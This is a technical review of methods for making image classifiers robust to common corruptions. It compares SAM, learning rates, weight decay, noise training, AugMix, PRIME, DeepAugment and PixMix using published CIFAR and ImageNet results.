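In the one-dimensional valley, with $w$ above zero, SAM's gradient is $h(w+\rho)$ instead of $hw$. The extra term, $h\rho$, pushes $w$ toward zero more strongly where the valley is more curved. SAM computes two gradients per step, which roughly doubles the computation needed for training.

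DAMP (data augmentation via multiplicative perturbation) changes the weights at random instead of choosing harmful changes. At each step, it multiplies every weight by its own random factor, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 1. It computes only one gradient, using the altered weights, and applies it to the original ones. The name refers to data augmentation because the factors act on the weights much as random changes in brightness would act on the inputs.

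Adaptive SAM scales the change to each weight by that weight's size, as DAMP does, but chooses the changes to raise the loss, as SAM does.

### Corruption accuracy over ten matched seeds

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, tested weight decay, SAM and simple augmentation separately and in combination, with ten seeds for each condition. For a given seed, every condition used the same initial weights and the same order of training images, so neither could explain a difference between conditions.

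The CIFAR-10 experiments trained ResNet-18 for 100 epochs with momentum of 0.9, at two learning rates and two batch sizes. The learning rate was constant during each run. Weight decay was 0.0005, SAM's radius was 0.05, and augmentation consisted of random crops and mirroring. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10-C in per cent, averaged over ten seeds. The standard errors are between 0.1 and 0.4 percentage points.

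| Training | Rate 0.001, batch 256 | Rate 0.001, batch 128 | Rate 0.01, batch 256 | Rate 0.01, batch 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 58.6 | 63.0 | 70.8 | 72.0 |
| Weight decay | 58.6 | 62.9 | 68.5 | 71.0 |
| SAM | 66.3 | 69.8 | 72.6 | 73.1 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 67.1 | 70.2 | 73.1 | 72.8 |
| Augmentation | 68.8 | 71.5 | 72.9 | 72.6 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 71.4 | 72.9 | 73.5 | 73.6 |

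The learning rate made the largest difference. Raising it from 0.001 to 0.01 improved the baseline's corruption accuracy by 12.2 points with batches of 256 and by 8.9 points with batches of 128. Halving the batch size added 4.4 points at the low learning rate but only 1.1 at the high one. Halving it also doubles the number of training steps in 100 epochs, which may explain part of the gain.

Most of the improvement in corruption accuracy came from the classifier becoming more accurate overall. With batches of 256, the baseline's clean accuracy rose from 72.0% to 83.8%, almost as much as its corruption accuracy, so the gap between them shrank only from 13.4 to 13.0 points. A rate of 0.001 was evidently too low for this network. Even 0.01 may be too low, since Zimmer and Karame's ResNet-18 had its highest clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at rates of about 0.1, although they trained it for longer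 and with a different schedule.

SAM helped much more at the low learning rate than at the high one. It added 7.7 points with the larger batch and 6.7 with the smaller one at the low rate, but 1.8 and 1.1 at the high rate. A higher learning rate without SAM also did better than SAM at the low rate, and it requires no extra computation. A developer should therefore tune the learning rate before adding SAM, and compare the two with equal computing time. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained every condition for 100 epochs, which gave SAM about twice as many gradient computations.

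SAM's radius also affects corruption accuracy. At the low learning rate and with batches of 256, accuracy rose from 60.1% at a radius of 0.0025 to 66.3% at the usual 0.05 and 68.5% at 0.25. At 0.5 it fell to 52.8%, below the 58.6% reached without SAM. The network classified only about 64% of its training pictures correctly at that radius, which was evidently too large for it to learn the task.

Weight decay never improved ResNet-18's corruption accuracy on CIFAR-10-C when used alone. With a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 128, it raised clean accuracy from 85.0% to 87.3% but lowered corruption accuracy by one point, so choosing the setting by clean accuracy would have produced the less robust network. VGG19 lost more corruption accuracy at the higher learning rate, 3.2 points with batches of 256 and 5.0 with batches of 128. These experiments tried only one strength of weight decay, and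 a weaker setting might do less harm.

Results on other datasets and networks were mixed. The next table gives corruption accuracy in per cent. For Tiny ImageNet, the networks started from weights pre-trained on ImageNet, and the VGG19 had batch normalisation.

| Training | CIFAR-10-C, transformer | CIFAR-100-C, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100-C, VGG19 | CIFAR-100-C, transformer | Tiny ImageNet-C, ResNet-18 | Tiny ImageNet-C, VGG19 |
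|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 54.8 | 38.8 | 40.7 | 25.9 | 28.3 | 39.1 |
| Weight decay | 55.1 | 37.9 | 41.3 | 27.4 | 29.0 | 39.1 |
| SAM | 54.8 | 41.9 | 39.7 | 27.6 | 29.0 | 41.8 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 54.8 | 40.6 | 39.0 | 27.7 | 34.5 | 42.1 |
| Augmentation | 64.1 | 44.6 | 40.8 | 38.7 | 34.5 | 42.4 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 60.5 | 45.4 | 41.3 | 40.3 | 35.3 | 44.4 |

SAM helped ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100-C but slightly harmed VGG19. It made no difference to the transformer on CIFAR-10-C, where combining it with augmentation did worse than augmentation alone. Weight decay slightly improved the transformer on both datasets. So none of these settings is sure to help a new network.

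The Tiny ImageNet-C results for ResNet-18 should be read with some caution. Five of the six conditions have standard errors of about 0.9 points, while the error for weight decay with SAM is only 0.06. Adding SAM to weight decay also appears to raise the score from 29.0% to 34.5%, a larger gain than the 3.0 points from the same change with VGG19. The scores are not directly comparable with other published ones, because Mason-Williams and colleagues generated a complete version of Tiny ImageNet-C after finding that the downloadable one covered only 182 of the 200 categories.

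### Sharper networks that were more robust

When Mason-Williams and colleagues compared training methods at the same learning rate and batch size, the more robust networks were usually sharper, the opposite of what we would expect if flatness caused robustness. One of their three measures, relative flatness, is higher for sharper networks, despite its name. In the first column of the CIFAR-10-C table, it was 35 for the baseline, 75 with SAM and 4,971 with augmentation and SAM, the most robust combination. Weight decay raised it to 60 without improving corruption accuracy.

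The relationship reverses across the columns. The baseline's relative flatness value fell from 34.6 to 27.9, 16.6 and 8.8 as its corruption accuracy rose from 58.6% to 72.0%. Lower values mean flatter networks, so flatter baselines were more robust, even though within each column SAM and augmentation made networks both sharper and more robust. Mason-Williams and colleagues call this an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. A correlation between flatness and robustness can therefore depend entirely on which networks a researcher compares.

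They suggest that sharpness partly reflects how complicated a task the network has learned. To test this, they trained small networks to separate two rings of points and moved the rings closer together. All the networks still classified every test point correctly, but those trained on closer rings were sharper. A narrow gap between categories can apparently make a solution sharper without making it less accurate. Augmentation might have a similar effect because it gives the network more varied pictures to fit.

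Another possible explanation is that the baseline looks flat mainly because it is extremely confident about its training images. For the cross-entropy loss at $\tau=1$, the curvature with respect to the correct category's score is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is that category's probability. The baseline ended training with an average loss of about 0.0001, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 0.9999 and a curvature of about 0.0001. At a probability of 0.99, the curvature would be 0.0099, about 100 times as high. Anything that reduces the model's confidence, including weight decay, would therefore make it look sharper.

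Andriushchenko and colleagues point out the same weakness even in adaptive sharpness. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, scaling up its scores keeps lowering its sharpness without changing its predictions. They correct for this by dividing each image's scores by their standard deviation before computing the loss.

The correction did not produce evidence for the flatness hypothesis. The measurements covered 56 vision transformers that other researchers had trained from scratch on ImageNet with different amounts of augmentation, weight decay and other regularisation. With or without the correction, the rank correlation between sharpness and error was close to zero or negative, both on ImageNet and on variants of it with different kinds of pictures. Where it was negative, sharper networks tended to make fewer errors.

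Across their experiments, which also covered CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned image and text models, sharpness correlated more strongly with training settings such as the learning rate than with generalisation. That would explain why earlier studies disagreed. A high learning rate produces flatter networks, which will be more accurate if the task suits a high rate and less accurate if it suits a lower one. In both cases, the learning rate would be responsible for the accuracy, and flatness would be a side effect.

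### The case for flatness

Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, defend the link with a mathematical argument. They begin with a change $\Delta$ to the weights and look for a change $\delta$ to the picture that has the same effect on the network's output:

$$f(x;\,w+\Delta)=f(x+\delta;\,w)$$

Here $f$ stands for the network's full output instead of its chosen label. Let $\sigma_{\max}^{w}$ be the output's greatest sensitivity to the weights, and let $\sigma_{\min}^{x}$ be its smallest sensitivity to the picture $x$. Their theorem states that a weight change of size $\gamma$ always has a matching picture change no larger than

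$$\max_{x}\left(\frac{\sigma_{\max}^{w}}{\sigma_{\min}^{x}}\right)\gamma$$

Suppose that augmentation covers every change to each training picture up to a size $\gamma_A$, and that the network learns to keep its loss low for all of them. The loss must then also stay low for weight changes up to $\gamma_A$ divided by the ratio in brackets. If the ratio is 50 and $\gamma_A$ is 1, the solution is flat for weight changes up to 0.02. A matching theorem covers the converse, so a sufficiently flat solution should tolerate small changes to its training pictures.

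Yoo and Yoon also derive an upper limit on the loss for changed images. This limit falls as augmentation covers a wider area. They report that, of the five augmentation methods they tested, those that produced many images close to the original tended to improve robustness most consistently. On CIFAR-100, for example, AugMix produced many such images, while two methods that restyle images with neural networks produced almost none.

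The argument has several gaps when applied to common corruptions. It guarantees only that the least flat perfect solution with augmentation is at least as flat as the least flat one without it, and training may find other solutions. The upper limit on the error rate also includes a term for how much the test pictures differ from the training pictures. This term approaches its maximum of 1 when the two sets are easy to tell apart, as clean and very noisy pictures are. The limit is then almost uninformative, because an error rate can never exceed 1.

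However, the sharp but robust networks of Mason-Williams and colleagues do not directly contradict the theorem. Their augmentation shifted each picture by up to four pixels in each direction and sometimes mirrored it, which gives at most 162 versions. These versions do not cover every small change, so the theorem's main assumption does not hold.

Flatness may still contribute to robustness in some networks, but the evidence does not justify choosing between networks by their flatness. Measuring accuracy on the benchmark's four validation corruptions tests robustness more directly and usually takes less computation than measuring sharpness carefully.

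### Large learning rates and false cues

In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) argue for high learning rates for a different reason, which is that they make models more robust to spurious correlations. A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and a category that holds in the training pictures but not in general. If most training photographs of cows show grass, a classifier may learn to recognise grass and then fail on a cow standing on a beach.

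One of their datasets, Corrupted CIFAR-10, is easy to confuse with CIFAR-10-C. In Corrupted CIFAR-10, the training pictures are themselves corrupted, and each category usually has its own type of corruption. For instance, most aeroplanes might be foggy and most frogs noisy. About 10% of the training pictures break this pattern. In the test set, the type of corruption is unrelated to the category, so a network that has learned to label foggy pictures as aeroplanes will do badly.

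CIFAR-10-C normally tests corruptions that the network has not seen in training. Corrupted CIFAR-10 tests whether a network ignores a misleading pattern among familiar corruptions, so a high score on it does not show that the network can handle corruptions it has not seen.

On Corrupted CIFAR-10, ResNet-18's accuracy ranged from 35.2% to 47.8% across learning rates from 0.001 to 0.5, and higher rates generally did better. ResNet-50's ranged from 36.3% to 45.5%. Barsbey and colleagues trained each network with a constant learning rate until it classified every training image correctly, so the differences do not come from some networks failing to fit the training data.

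The proposed explanation is that confident mistakes cause the effect. Networks learn easy cues early, whatever the learning rate. At a high rate, their output scores also grow quickly, so they become very confident in answers based on a false cue. The few images that contradict the cue then produce an enormous loss and dominate the next training steps.

Larger scores concentrate the loss on a network's mistakes. Suppose that a network choosing between two categories follows a false cue on a batch of 100 pictures, and the cue points to the wrong category in 10 of them. If the chosen category always scores 2 points above the other, the loss is 0.127 for each correct answer and 2.127 for each mistake, so the 10 mistakes account for 65% of the batch's total loss. If all the scores become three times as large, the losses are 0.0025 and 6.0025, and the mistakes account for 99.6%. Training can then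 reduce the loss almost only by correcting the mistakes, which requires the network to give up the false cue.

Two of their observations fit this account. Across datasets, test accuracy was highest in the networks where the pattern-breaking pictures had, at their peak, made up the largest share of the loss. The effect also appeared early in training. When the researchers trained ResNet-18 on ordinary CIFAR-10 at a learning rate of 0.1 and then cut it to 0.001, 1,000 steps at the higher rate (two epochs at their batch size of 100) gave nearly the full benefit.

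Other settings could have similar effects. The researchers varied each one on pictures that combined a CIFAR-10 object with a handwritten digit, with the digit as the false cue. The table gives ResNet-18's lowest and highest accuracy over the values they tried for each setting.

| Setting varied | Lowest accuracy (%) | Highest accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 24.3 | 47.5 |
| Batch size | 26.0 | 46.2 |
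| Momentum | 25.9 | 46.4 |
| Penalty on squared weights | 24.2 | 47.1 |
| Adaptive SAM's radius | 26.3 | 34.1 |

Learning rate, batch size and momentum may have given similar results because all three affect the size and noise of the steps. A penalty on squared weights is equivalent to weight decay in this kind of training. It helped here but not on CIFAR-10-C, perhaps because Barsbey and colleagues tried values up to 0.075, which is 150 times the value Mason-Williams and colleagues used. Adaptive SAM helped least, which is further evidence that flatness is not the main benefit of a high learning rate.

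Reliance on false cues might also affect robustness to common corruptions. Barsbey and colleagues found that, on ordinary CIFAR-10, networks trained at low learning rates relied more on backgrounds, colours and textures, while those trained at high rates relied more on the outlines of objects. Noise and blur destroy fine texture before they hide an outline, so a high learning rate could improve robustness to them. The paper's example pictures are weak evidence for the finding, because the researchers chose ones that the high-rate networks usually classified correctly and the low-rate networks usually did not. Their measurements of how much each network relied on the background also support the finding, but they did not test these networks on CIFAR-10-C.

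### Opposite effects on two kinds of attack

The best learning rate for defending against adversarial attacks depends on what the attacker can do. Zimmer and Karame studied two attacks that do not require access to the network's weights. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes perturbations on substitute networks, hoping they also fool the target network. In a query attack, the attacker sends many altered images to the target and uses its outputs to improve the next one.

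The researchers trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 15 learning rates. Each attack could change every pixel value by up to 8/255. The transfer attack used ten substitute networks, and the query attack had 500 attempts per image. The table shows some of the results for a single network, with accuracy in per cent.

| Learning rate | Clean pictures | Transfer attack | Query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83 | 48 | 13 |
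| 0.001 | 89 | 31 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 93 | 1 | 22 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 0 | 26 |
| 0.4 | 93 | 0 | 26 |

Changing the learning rate had the largest effects on ensembles of three networks, each trained on a different third of the data, whose scores were averaged. Lowering the learning rate raised accuracy under the transfer attack by up to 64 percentage points, from 2% to 66%. Raising it improved accuracy under the query attack by up to 28 points, from 20% to 48%. But clean accuracy was 83% at the learning rate that gave 66% under the transfer attack, compared with 92% at the higher rates. The trends were the same on ImageNet, but the effects were smaller.

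Zimmer and Karame attribute both trends to smoothness. A high learning rate makes the target's loss change more gradually as the pixels change, so a query attack needs a larger perturbation to succeed. But the substitute networks are usually smooth too, so their gradients resemble those of a smooth target. When the target is trained at a low rate, its gradients point in directions almost unrelated to the substitutes' gradients, so perturbations computed on the substitutes often fail to fool it.

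The apparent protection at low learning rates may depend on how the attacker trains the substitute networks, which here used the default settings, including a learning rate of 0.1. An attacker who suspected a low rate could train substitutes at low rates too, which might make more of the attacks succeed. The low-rate network is also not robust in the worst case, since its accuracy under the query attack was 13%.

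A mismatch between gradients, like gradient masking, offers no protection against common corruptions. The query attack's results are probably the better guide to corruption robustness, because smoothness should also help with mild noise. They are consistent with Mason-Williams and colleagues' finding that corruption accuracy was higher at their higher learning rate, but neither attack can replace a test on corrupted images.

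### Testing the learning rate on its own

Two learning rates are too few to show where corruption accuracy peaks, or whether it peaks at the same rate as clean accuracy. Zimmer and Karame's 15 rates, from 0.0001 to 0.4, would cover the range well if each network also had a CIFAR-10-C score. The experiment would also need at least five seeds per rate, constant batch size, weight decay and augmentation, and separate results for each corruption type.

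The most informative comparison would be between networks with equal clean accuracy. In Zimmer and Karame's results, a single ResNet-18 reached 93% accuracy on clean pictures at learning rates of both 0.01 and 0.4. If the network trained at 0.4 had clearly higher accuracy on corrupted pictures, better general accuracy could not explain the difference. If the two networks scored the same, the learning rate would probably affect corruption accuracy only by changing accuracy on all pictures.

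Further runs could vary the batch size and learning rate together, keeping their ratio constant. If accuracy on corrupted images stayed similar across these runs, that would suggest that the noise in the steps matters more than either setting alone. All the runs would need the same number of steps, or the networks with small batches would also train for longer.

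## Choosing data augmentation

A higher learning rate raised corruption accuracy mostly by improving accuracy on all images. By contrast, the best augmentation methods can raise corruption accuracy on CIFAR-10-C by 15 points or more while barely changing clean accuracy. Standard random crops and mirroring don't achieve this. The methods below also alter colours, textures or individual pixel values, and most of them don't use the benchmark's own corruptions.

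### Adding noise to the training pictures

The simplest method adds an independent random number to every pixel value:

$$x'=\mathrm{clip}(x+\delta),\qquad \delta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

Pixel values run from 0 to 1 here, and the clip function sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. The developer has to choose the noise level σ and the share of images that receive noise.

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, fine-tuned a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet. They added noise to half of each batch and left the other half clean. A single level of about σ = 0.5 worked best. This is very strong noise; the Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C has σ = 0.08 at severity 1 and 0.38 at severity 5. In another version, they drew σ at random from ImageNet-C's five levels. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-C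 in per cent, with a last column for AugMix, described in the next part.

| Test pictures | Ordinary | Noise, σ = 0.5 | Noise, five levels | AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 29 | 58 | 67 | 41 |
| Shot noise | 27 | 59 | 65 | 41 |
| Impulse noise | 24 | 57 | 64 | 38 |
| Defocus blur | 39 | 47 | 43 | 48 |
| Glass blur | 27 | 38 | 33 | 35 |
| Motion blur | 39 | 43 | 41 | 54 |
| Zoom blur | 36 | 42 | 37 | 49 |
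| Snow | 33 | 35 | 34 | 40 |
| Frost | 38 | 44 | 42 | 44 |
| Fog | 46 | 44 | 45 | 47 |
| Brightness | 68 | 68 | 68 | 69 |
| Contrast | 39 | 39 | 41 | 51 |
| Elastic transformation | 45 | 50 | 48 | 52 |
| Pixelation | 45 | 55 | 50 | 57 |
| JPEG compression | 53 | 62 | 60 | 60 |
| All 15 types | 39.2 | 49.4 | 49.2 | 48.3 |
| The 12 types without noise | 42.3 | 47.1 | 45.2 | 50.4 |
| Clean | 76.1 | 75.9 | 76.1 | 77.5 |

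Training with σ = 0.5 doubled accuracy on all three noise types and barely lowered it on clean pictures. It also helped with most kinds of blur and with pixelation, but accuracy on fog fell by two points and contrast did not improve. Matching the benchmark's noise levels raised accuracy on noise further but helped less elsewhere. The two versions have nearly the same overall average, so the average alone is not enough to choose between them. Rusak and colleagues compared noise levels using ImageNet-C itself, which probably slightly overstates the accuracy of the best one.

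These gains are much larger than the noise-trained Inception v3's, described earlier, which were less than four points on the stored noisy pictures. That network was trained from scratch with noise on every picture, at levels drawn between zero and a maximum. The architecture does not explain the difference, because Rusak and colleagues applied their own recipe to Inception v3 and did better than the earlier network on every corruption except fog, brightness and elastic transformation. Fine-tuning may be part of the reason, since a ResNet-50 they trained from scratch with noise also did worse than the fine-tuned one.

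Gaussian noise is one of the 15 test types, so the score of a model trained on it does not measure robustness to unseen noise. Speckle noise is nominally not a test type, and training on it gave 46.4% overall. But it is the only noise among the validation corruptions, so a developer who trains on it has no unseen noise left for tuning.

A small share of noisy training pictures may be enough if the aim is to handle one known corruption. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues, 2026) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 0% to 100% of the training pictures damaged, using ten runs per setting. When salt-and-pepper noise replaced a fifth of the pixels in the test pictures, a network trained only on clean pictures labelled about 25% of them correctly. Adding the same noise to 10% to 20% of the training pictures raised accuracy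 on noisy pictures to about 91%, while accuracy on clean pictures stayed between 91% and 92%. Larger shares added little. Training on strong blur was riskier, because accuracy on clean pictures fell as the share of blurred pictures grew. The researchers tested each network only on the kind and strength of damage it had trained on, so a 10% share may not be enough for unfamiliar corruptions.

Mixing several kinds of noise seems to help with a wider range of corruptions than using one. In *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random p-norm Corruptions*, Siedel, Shao and colleagues (2023) drew random noise and limited its size using $p$-norms with different values of $p$. With $p=0$, a few pixel values jump to their minimum or maximum. With $p=2$, the noise resembles Gaussian noise, and with $p=\infty$, each value shifts by a random amount drawn from a uniform distribution.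 The table shows error rates in per cent for a DenseNet on CIFAR-100.

| Noise in training | Clean | CIFAR-100-C, all 19 types | The 15 types without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2 | 51.3 | 46.2 |
| $p=2$, weaker | 24.8 | 48.9 | 45.7 |
| $p=2$, stronger | 29.0 | 46.3 | 46.4 |
| $p=\infty$, stronger | 28.9 | 47.7 | 47.0 |
| Mixture of $p=0$, 2 and $\infty$ | 26.0 | 39.3 | 41.8 |

The stronger single noises raised clean error by almost six points and did not reduce error on blur, weather and digital corruptions. The mixture cut error on those types by 4.4 points and raised clean error by about half as much. The benefit was far smaller on Tiny ImageNet, where the mixture lowered error, averaged over three architectures, by 2.8 points on all corruption types and by 0.7 points excluding noise corruptions. No single noise made a significant difference there.

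### How AugMix works

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, built their training pictures from simple editing operations such as rotating, shifting, posterising (reducing the number of shades) and solarising (inverting the bright pixels). They left out noise, blur, contrast, brightness, colour and sharpness changes, so that their list would not overlap with ImageNet-C. For each training picture, the method goes through these steps:

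1. Build three chains of one to three randomly chosen operations, each with a random strength, and apply each chain to its own copy of the picture.
2. Draw three random weights $w_1,w_2,w_3$ that add up to 1, and take the weighted average of the three results.
3. Draw a random number $m$ between 0 and 1, and blend that average with the original.
4. Repeat the first three steps to get a second mixed picture.
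5. Compute the loss from the original and both mixed pictures, and update the network.

Steps 2 and 3 amount to

$$x_{\text{mix}}=m\,x+(1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3}w_i\,\mathrm{chain}_i(x)$$

By default, every combination of weights is equally likely, and so is every value of $m$.

Suppose a picture is a single row of four grey pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The first chain shifts the row one pixel to the right. The second inverts values of 128 or more. The third reduces the row to four shades and then shifts it one pixel to the left. The chains have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and $m=0.6$.

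| Step | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 200 | 120 | 60 | 20 |
| Chain 1: shift right | 0 | 200 | 120 | 60 |
| Chain 2: solarise | 55 | 120 | 60 | 20 |
| Chain 3: posterise, shift left | 64 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted average of the chains | 29 | 136 | 78 | 36 |
| Mixed picture | 132 | 126 | 67 | 26 |

For example, the first pixel of the mixed picture is $0.6\times200+0.4\times29.3\approx132$. The mixed row still runs from light to dark, although the average of the chains does not. Long chains of edits can make a picture unrecognisable, and blending in the original limits the damage.

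The loss has two parts:

$$\ell(p_{\text{orig}},y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(p_{\text{orig}},p_1,p_2)$$

Here $p_{\text{orig}}$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the network's probabilities for the original and the two mixed pictures, and λ sets the weight of the second part. The first part is the usual cross-entropy loss, computed on the original only. The second part, the consistency loss, is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the three sets of probabilities disagree:

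$$\mathrm{JS}=\tfrac13\sum_{q}\sum_k q_k\ln\frac{q_k}{M_k}$$

The outer sum runs over the three sets of probabilities $q$, the inner sum runs over the categories $k$, and $M$ is the average of the three sets. Suppose there are two categories, and the network gives the first category a probability of 0.9 for the original picture, 0.8 for one mixed picture and 0.4 for the other. Then $M=(0.7,0.3)$, the three inner sums are 0.116, 0.026 and 0.192, and the loss is 0.111. The loss would be zero if all three sets of probabilities were the same, so training pushes the network to give similar probabilities for all versions of a picture.

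### What AugMix gained, and from which parts

Hendrycks and colleagues compared AugMix with several popular augmentations on four CIFAR-10 networks. Cutout blanks out a square of the picture, CutMix pastes in a patch from another picture, and Mixup averages two pictures and their labels. AutoAugment searches for combinations of edits that improve accuracy, and the researchers removed the edits that overlap with the benchmark. The table shows averages over the four networks in per cent, with gaps in percentage points.

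| Augmentation | Clean accuracy | Corruption accuracy | Corruption gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops and mirroring only | 94.6 | 71.0 | 23.6 |
| Cutout | 95.1 | 69.8 | 25.3 |
| CutMix | 95.0 | 69.7 | 25.3 |
| AutoAugment, reduced | 95.0 | 74.0 | 21.0 |
| Mixup | 94.8 | 76.5 | 18.3 |
| AugMix | 94.9 | 87.5 | 7.4 |

The methods have nearly the same clean accuracy, so a developer who compared only clean accuracy would have no reason to prefer AugMix. Cutout and CutMix slightly lowered accuracy on corrupted images.

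The paper also tests a WideResNet with parts of the method switched on and off. The network's average error on CIFAR-10-C was 26.9% with ordinary training, and the table shows its error with random chains of edits.

| | One chain, no mixing | Several chains, mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Without the consistency loss | 17.0% | 13.1% |
| With the consistency loss | 14.7% | 11.2% |

Random chains alone account for 9.9 of the 15.7 points of improvement. Mixing then removes about four more points of error and the consistency loss about two, regardless of which is added first. The consistency loss helps least but adds the most computation, because it triples the number of images in each training step. The later PixMix study reports that it also uses at least three times the usual amount of memory.

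On ImageNet, AugMix lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 80.6 to 68.4 and its clean error from 23.9% to 22.4%. Error fell on all 15 corruption types, most on contrast. But the AugMix network was trained for 180 epochs, twice the usual 90 for ResNet-50, and longer training may explain part of the gain. Other papers report an mCE of about 65 for the published AugMix network and about 77 for an ordinary ResNet-50, which is nearly the same improvement.

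AugMix and noise training average within about a point of each other on ImageNet-C, but the long table above shows that they help with different corruptions. AugMix is 11 points ahead on motion blur and 12 on contrast, while the network trained with noise at σ = 0.5 is 17 to 19 points ahead on noise.

### Other sources of variety

PRIME, PixMix and DeepAugment were also designed to show the network more varied pictures, but each gets its variety from somewhere else.

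**PRIME** replaces AugMix's list of edits with three families of random mathematical transformations. In Modas, Rade and colleagues (2021), in *PRIME*, the first family applies a random filter to the picture, the second bends it smoothly, and the third remaps its colours. The program chains and mixes them much as AugMix does. The colour transformation is

$$\gamma(x)=x+\sum_n\beta_n\sin(\pi n x)$$

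where $x$ is a pixel value between 0 and 1 and the $\beta_n$ are random numbers. The researchers use values of $n$ up to about 500. At $n=300$, two grey levels as close as 100 and 101 out of 255 are more than half a wave apart, so one may become lighter and the other darker. A smooth patch of sky turns speckled, although the method never adds random noise to individual pixels.

That helps to explain the next table, which gives the accuracy of ResNet-18 on a 100-category version of ImageNet-C, in per cent.

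| Transformations | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | All | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 48.6 | 54.8 | 62.6 | 49.7 | 88.0 |
| Filters | 60.7 | 55.4 | 66.6 | 72.9 | 64.1 | 87.3 |
| Bending | 30.1 | 56.2 | 57.6 | 65.4 | 53.8 | 87.0 |
| Colour | 67.4 | 52.6 | 54.4 | 67.1 | 59.9 | 86.9 |
| All three | 78.8 | 58.3 | 66.0 | 74.8 | 68.8 | 87.1 |

Colour changes gave the largest single gain on noise but none on weather. Random filters are the best choice for someone who wants only one family of augmentations. Modas and colleagues found that mixing produces images that resemble some test corruptions. A later section examines how much the gains depend on this resemblance.

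**DeepAugment** gets its distortions from damaged neural networks. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, took one network that compresses and rebuilds pictures and another that sharpens small ones. They passed each training picture through both while randomly zeroing, negating or otherwise disturbing the networks' weights and internal signals. The output still shows the same object, but with odd colours and textures. The result is two distorted copies of the whole training set, made before training starts. Modas and colleagues compared DeepAugment with AugMix and PRIME on ImageNet, using ResNet-50:

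| Augmentation | Clean accuracy (%) | Corruption accuracy (%) | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 38.1 | 76.7 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 48.3 | 65.3 |
| DeepAugment | 76.7 | 52.6 | 60.4 |
| PRIME | 77.0 | 55.0 | 57.5 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8 | 58.1 | 53.6 |
| DeepAugment and PRIME | 75.5 | 59.9 | 51.3 |

Of the methods used alone, PRIME did best, even though it ran without the consistency loss that AugMix used. Combining methods improved robustness further but lowered clean accuracy by about one to two points compared with either method alone.

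**PixMix** (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021) mixes training pictures with images from a collection of 14,230 fractals from an art website and 4,700 feature visualisations, which are computer-made patterns that strongly activate one unit of a network. Each training picture goes through up to four rounds of mixing and keeps its label. Each round adds or multiplies in either an image from the collection or an edited copy of the training picture itself. On CIFAR-10-C, PixMix lowered a WideResNet's average error from 26.4% to 9.5%, compared with 12.4% for AugMix without its consistency loss. On ImageNet-C, it lowered mCE from 78.2 to 65.8.

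In a test on CIFAR-100-C, most of the benefit was available without fractals. Mixing training pictures with the full collection cut the error from 50.0% to 30.5%, and mixing them with ordinary photographs from the web instead cut it to 34.5%, about four fifths of the improvement. Mixing each picture only with edited copies of itself did much worse.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent work on PixMix has focused on the pictures it mixes into the training images. *MoireDB* (2025) notes that some of the fractal art is copyrighted, which makes commercial use questionable, and introduces a set of interference patterns generated from formulas.

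*S²-FracMix* (2026) adds fractals only to the parts of a picture that matter most to the network's answer. It reports better scores than PixMix on all five of PixMix's measures, including corruption error. A library of 100 fractals worked almost as well as one of 400 (90.54% against 90.56% accuracy), so a developer may not need thousands of them. The gain in clean accuracy may be smaller than reported. The paper compares its own error of 19.8% with 22.6% for PixMix, but 22.6% is PixMix's published result for ImageNet. The PixMix figure it uses for adversarial attacks, 92.9%, comes from CIFAR-100, where PixMix's clean error was 20.3%. If the new results are also for CIFAR-100, the gain is half a point instead of nearly three.

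Yoo and Yoon's 2025 comparison gives another reason to test an augmentation on the dataset at hand. They link robustness to how many augmented images lie close to the original. DeepAugment produced many such images on ImageNet but almost none on CIFAR-100, so its good results on ImageNet-C may not carry over to small images.

These gains are small compared with those from large-scale pre-training. The best combination in the table above gives ResNet-50 an mCE of 51.3, while the frozen DINOv3 model scores 19.6. DINOv3 is much larger and takes larger images, so augmentation remains the main option for a developer who needs a small network or has to train from scratch.

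### Reading the RobustBench leaderboard

RobustBench lists 23 entries for common corruptions on CIFAR-10, and the newest date from 2022. The list is therefore a good record of how augmentation methods compared at that time, but not of the best accuracy possible today. These are some of the entries, with accuracies in per cent:

| Rank | Training | Network | Clean | Corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
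| 1 | Ensemble of pruned networks | WideResNet-18-2 | 96.56 | 92.78 |
| 2 | NoisyMix | WideResNet-28-4 | 96.73 | 92.78 |
| 3 | Adversarial augmentations | ResNet-50 | 94.93 | 92.17 |
| 4 | AugMix, pruned | WideResNet-18-2 | 96.66 | 90.94 |
| 7 | AugMix | ResNeXt-29 | 95.83 | 89.09 |
| 8 | PRIME | ResNet-18 | 93.06 | 89.05 |
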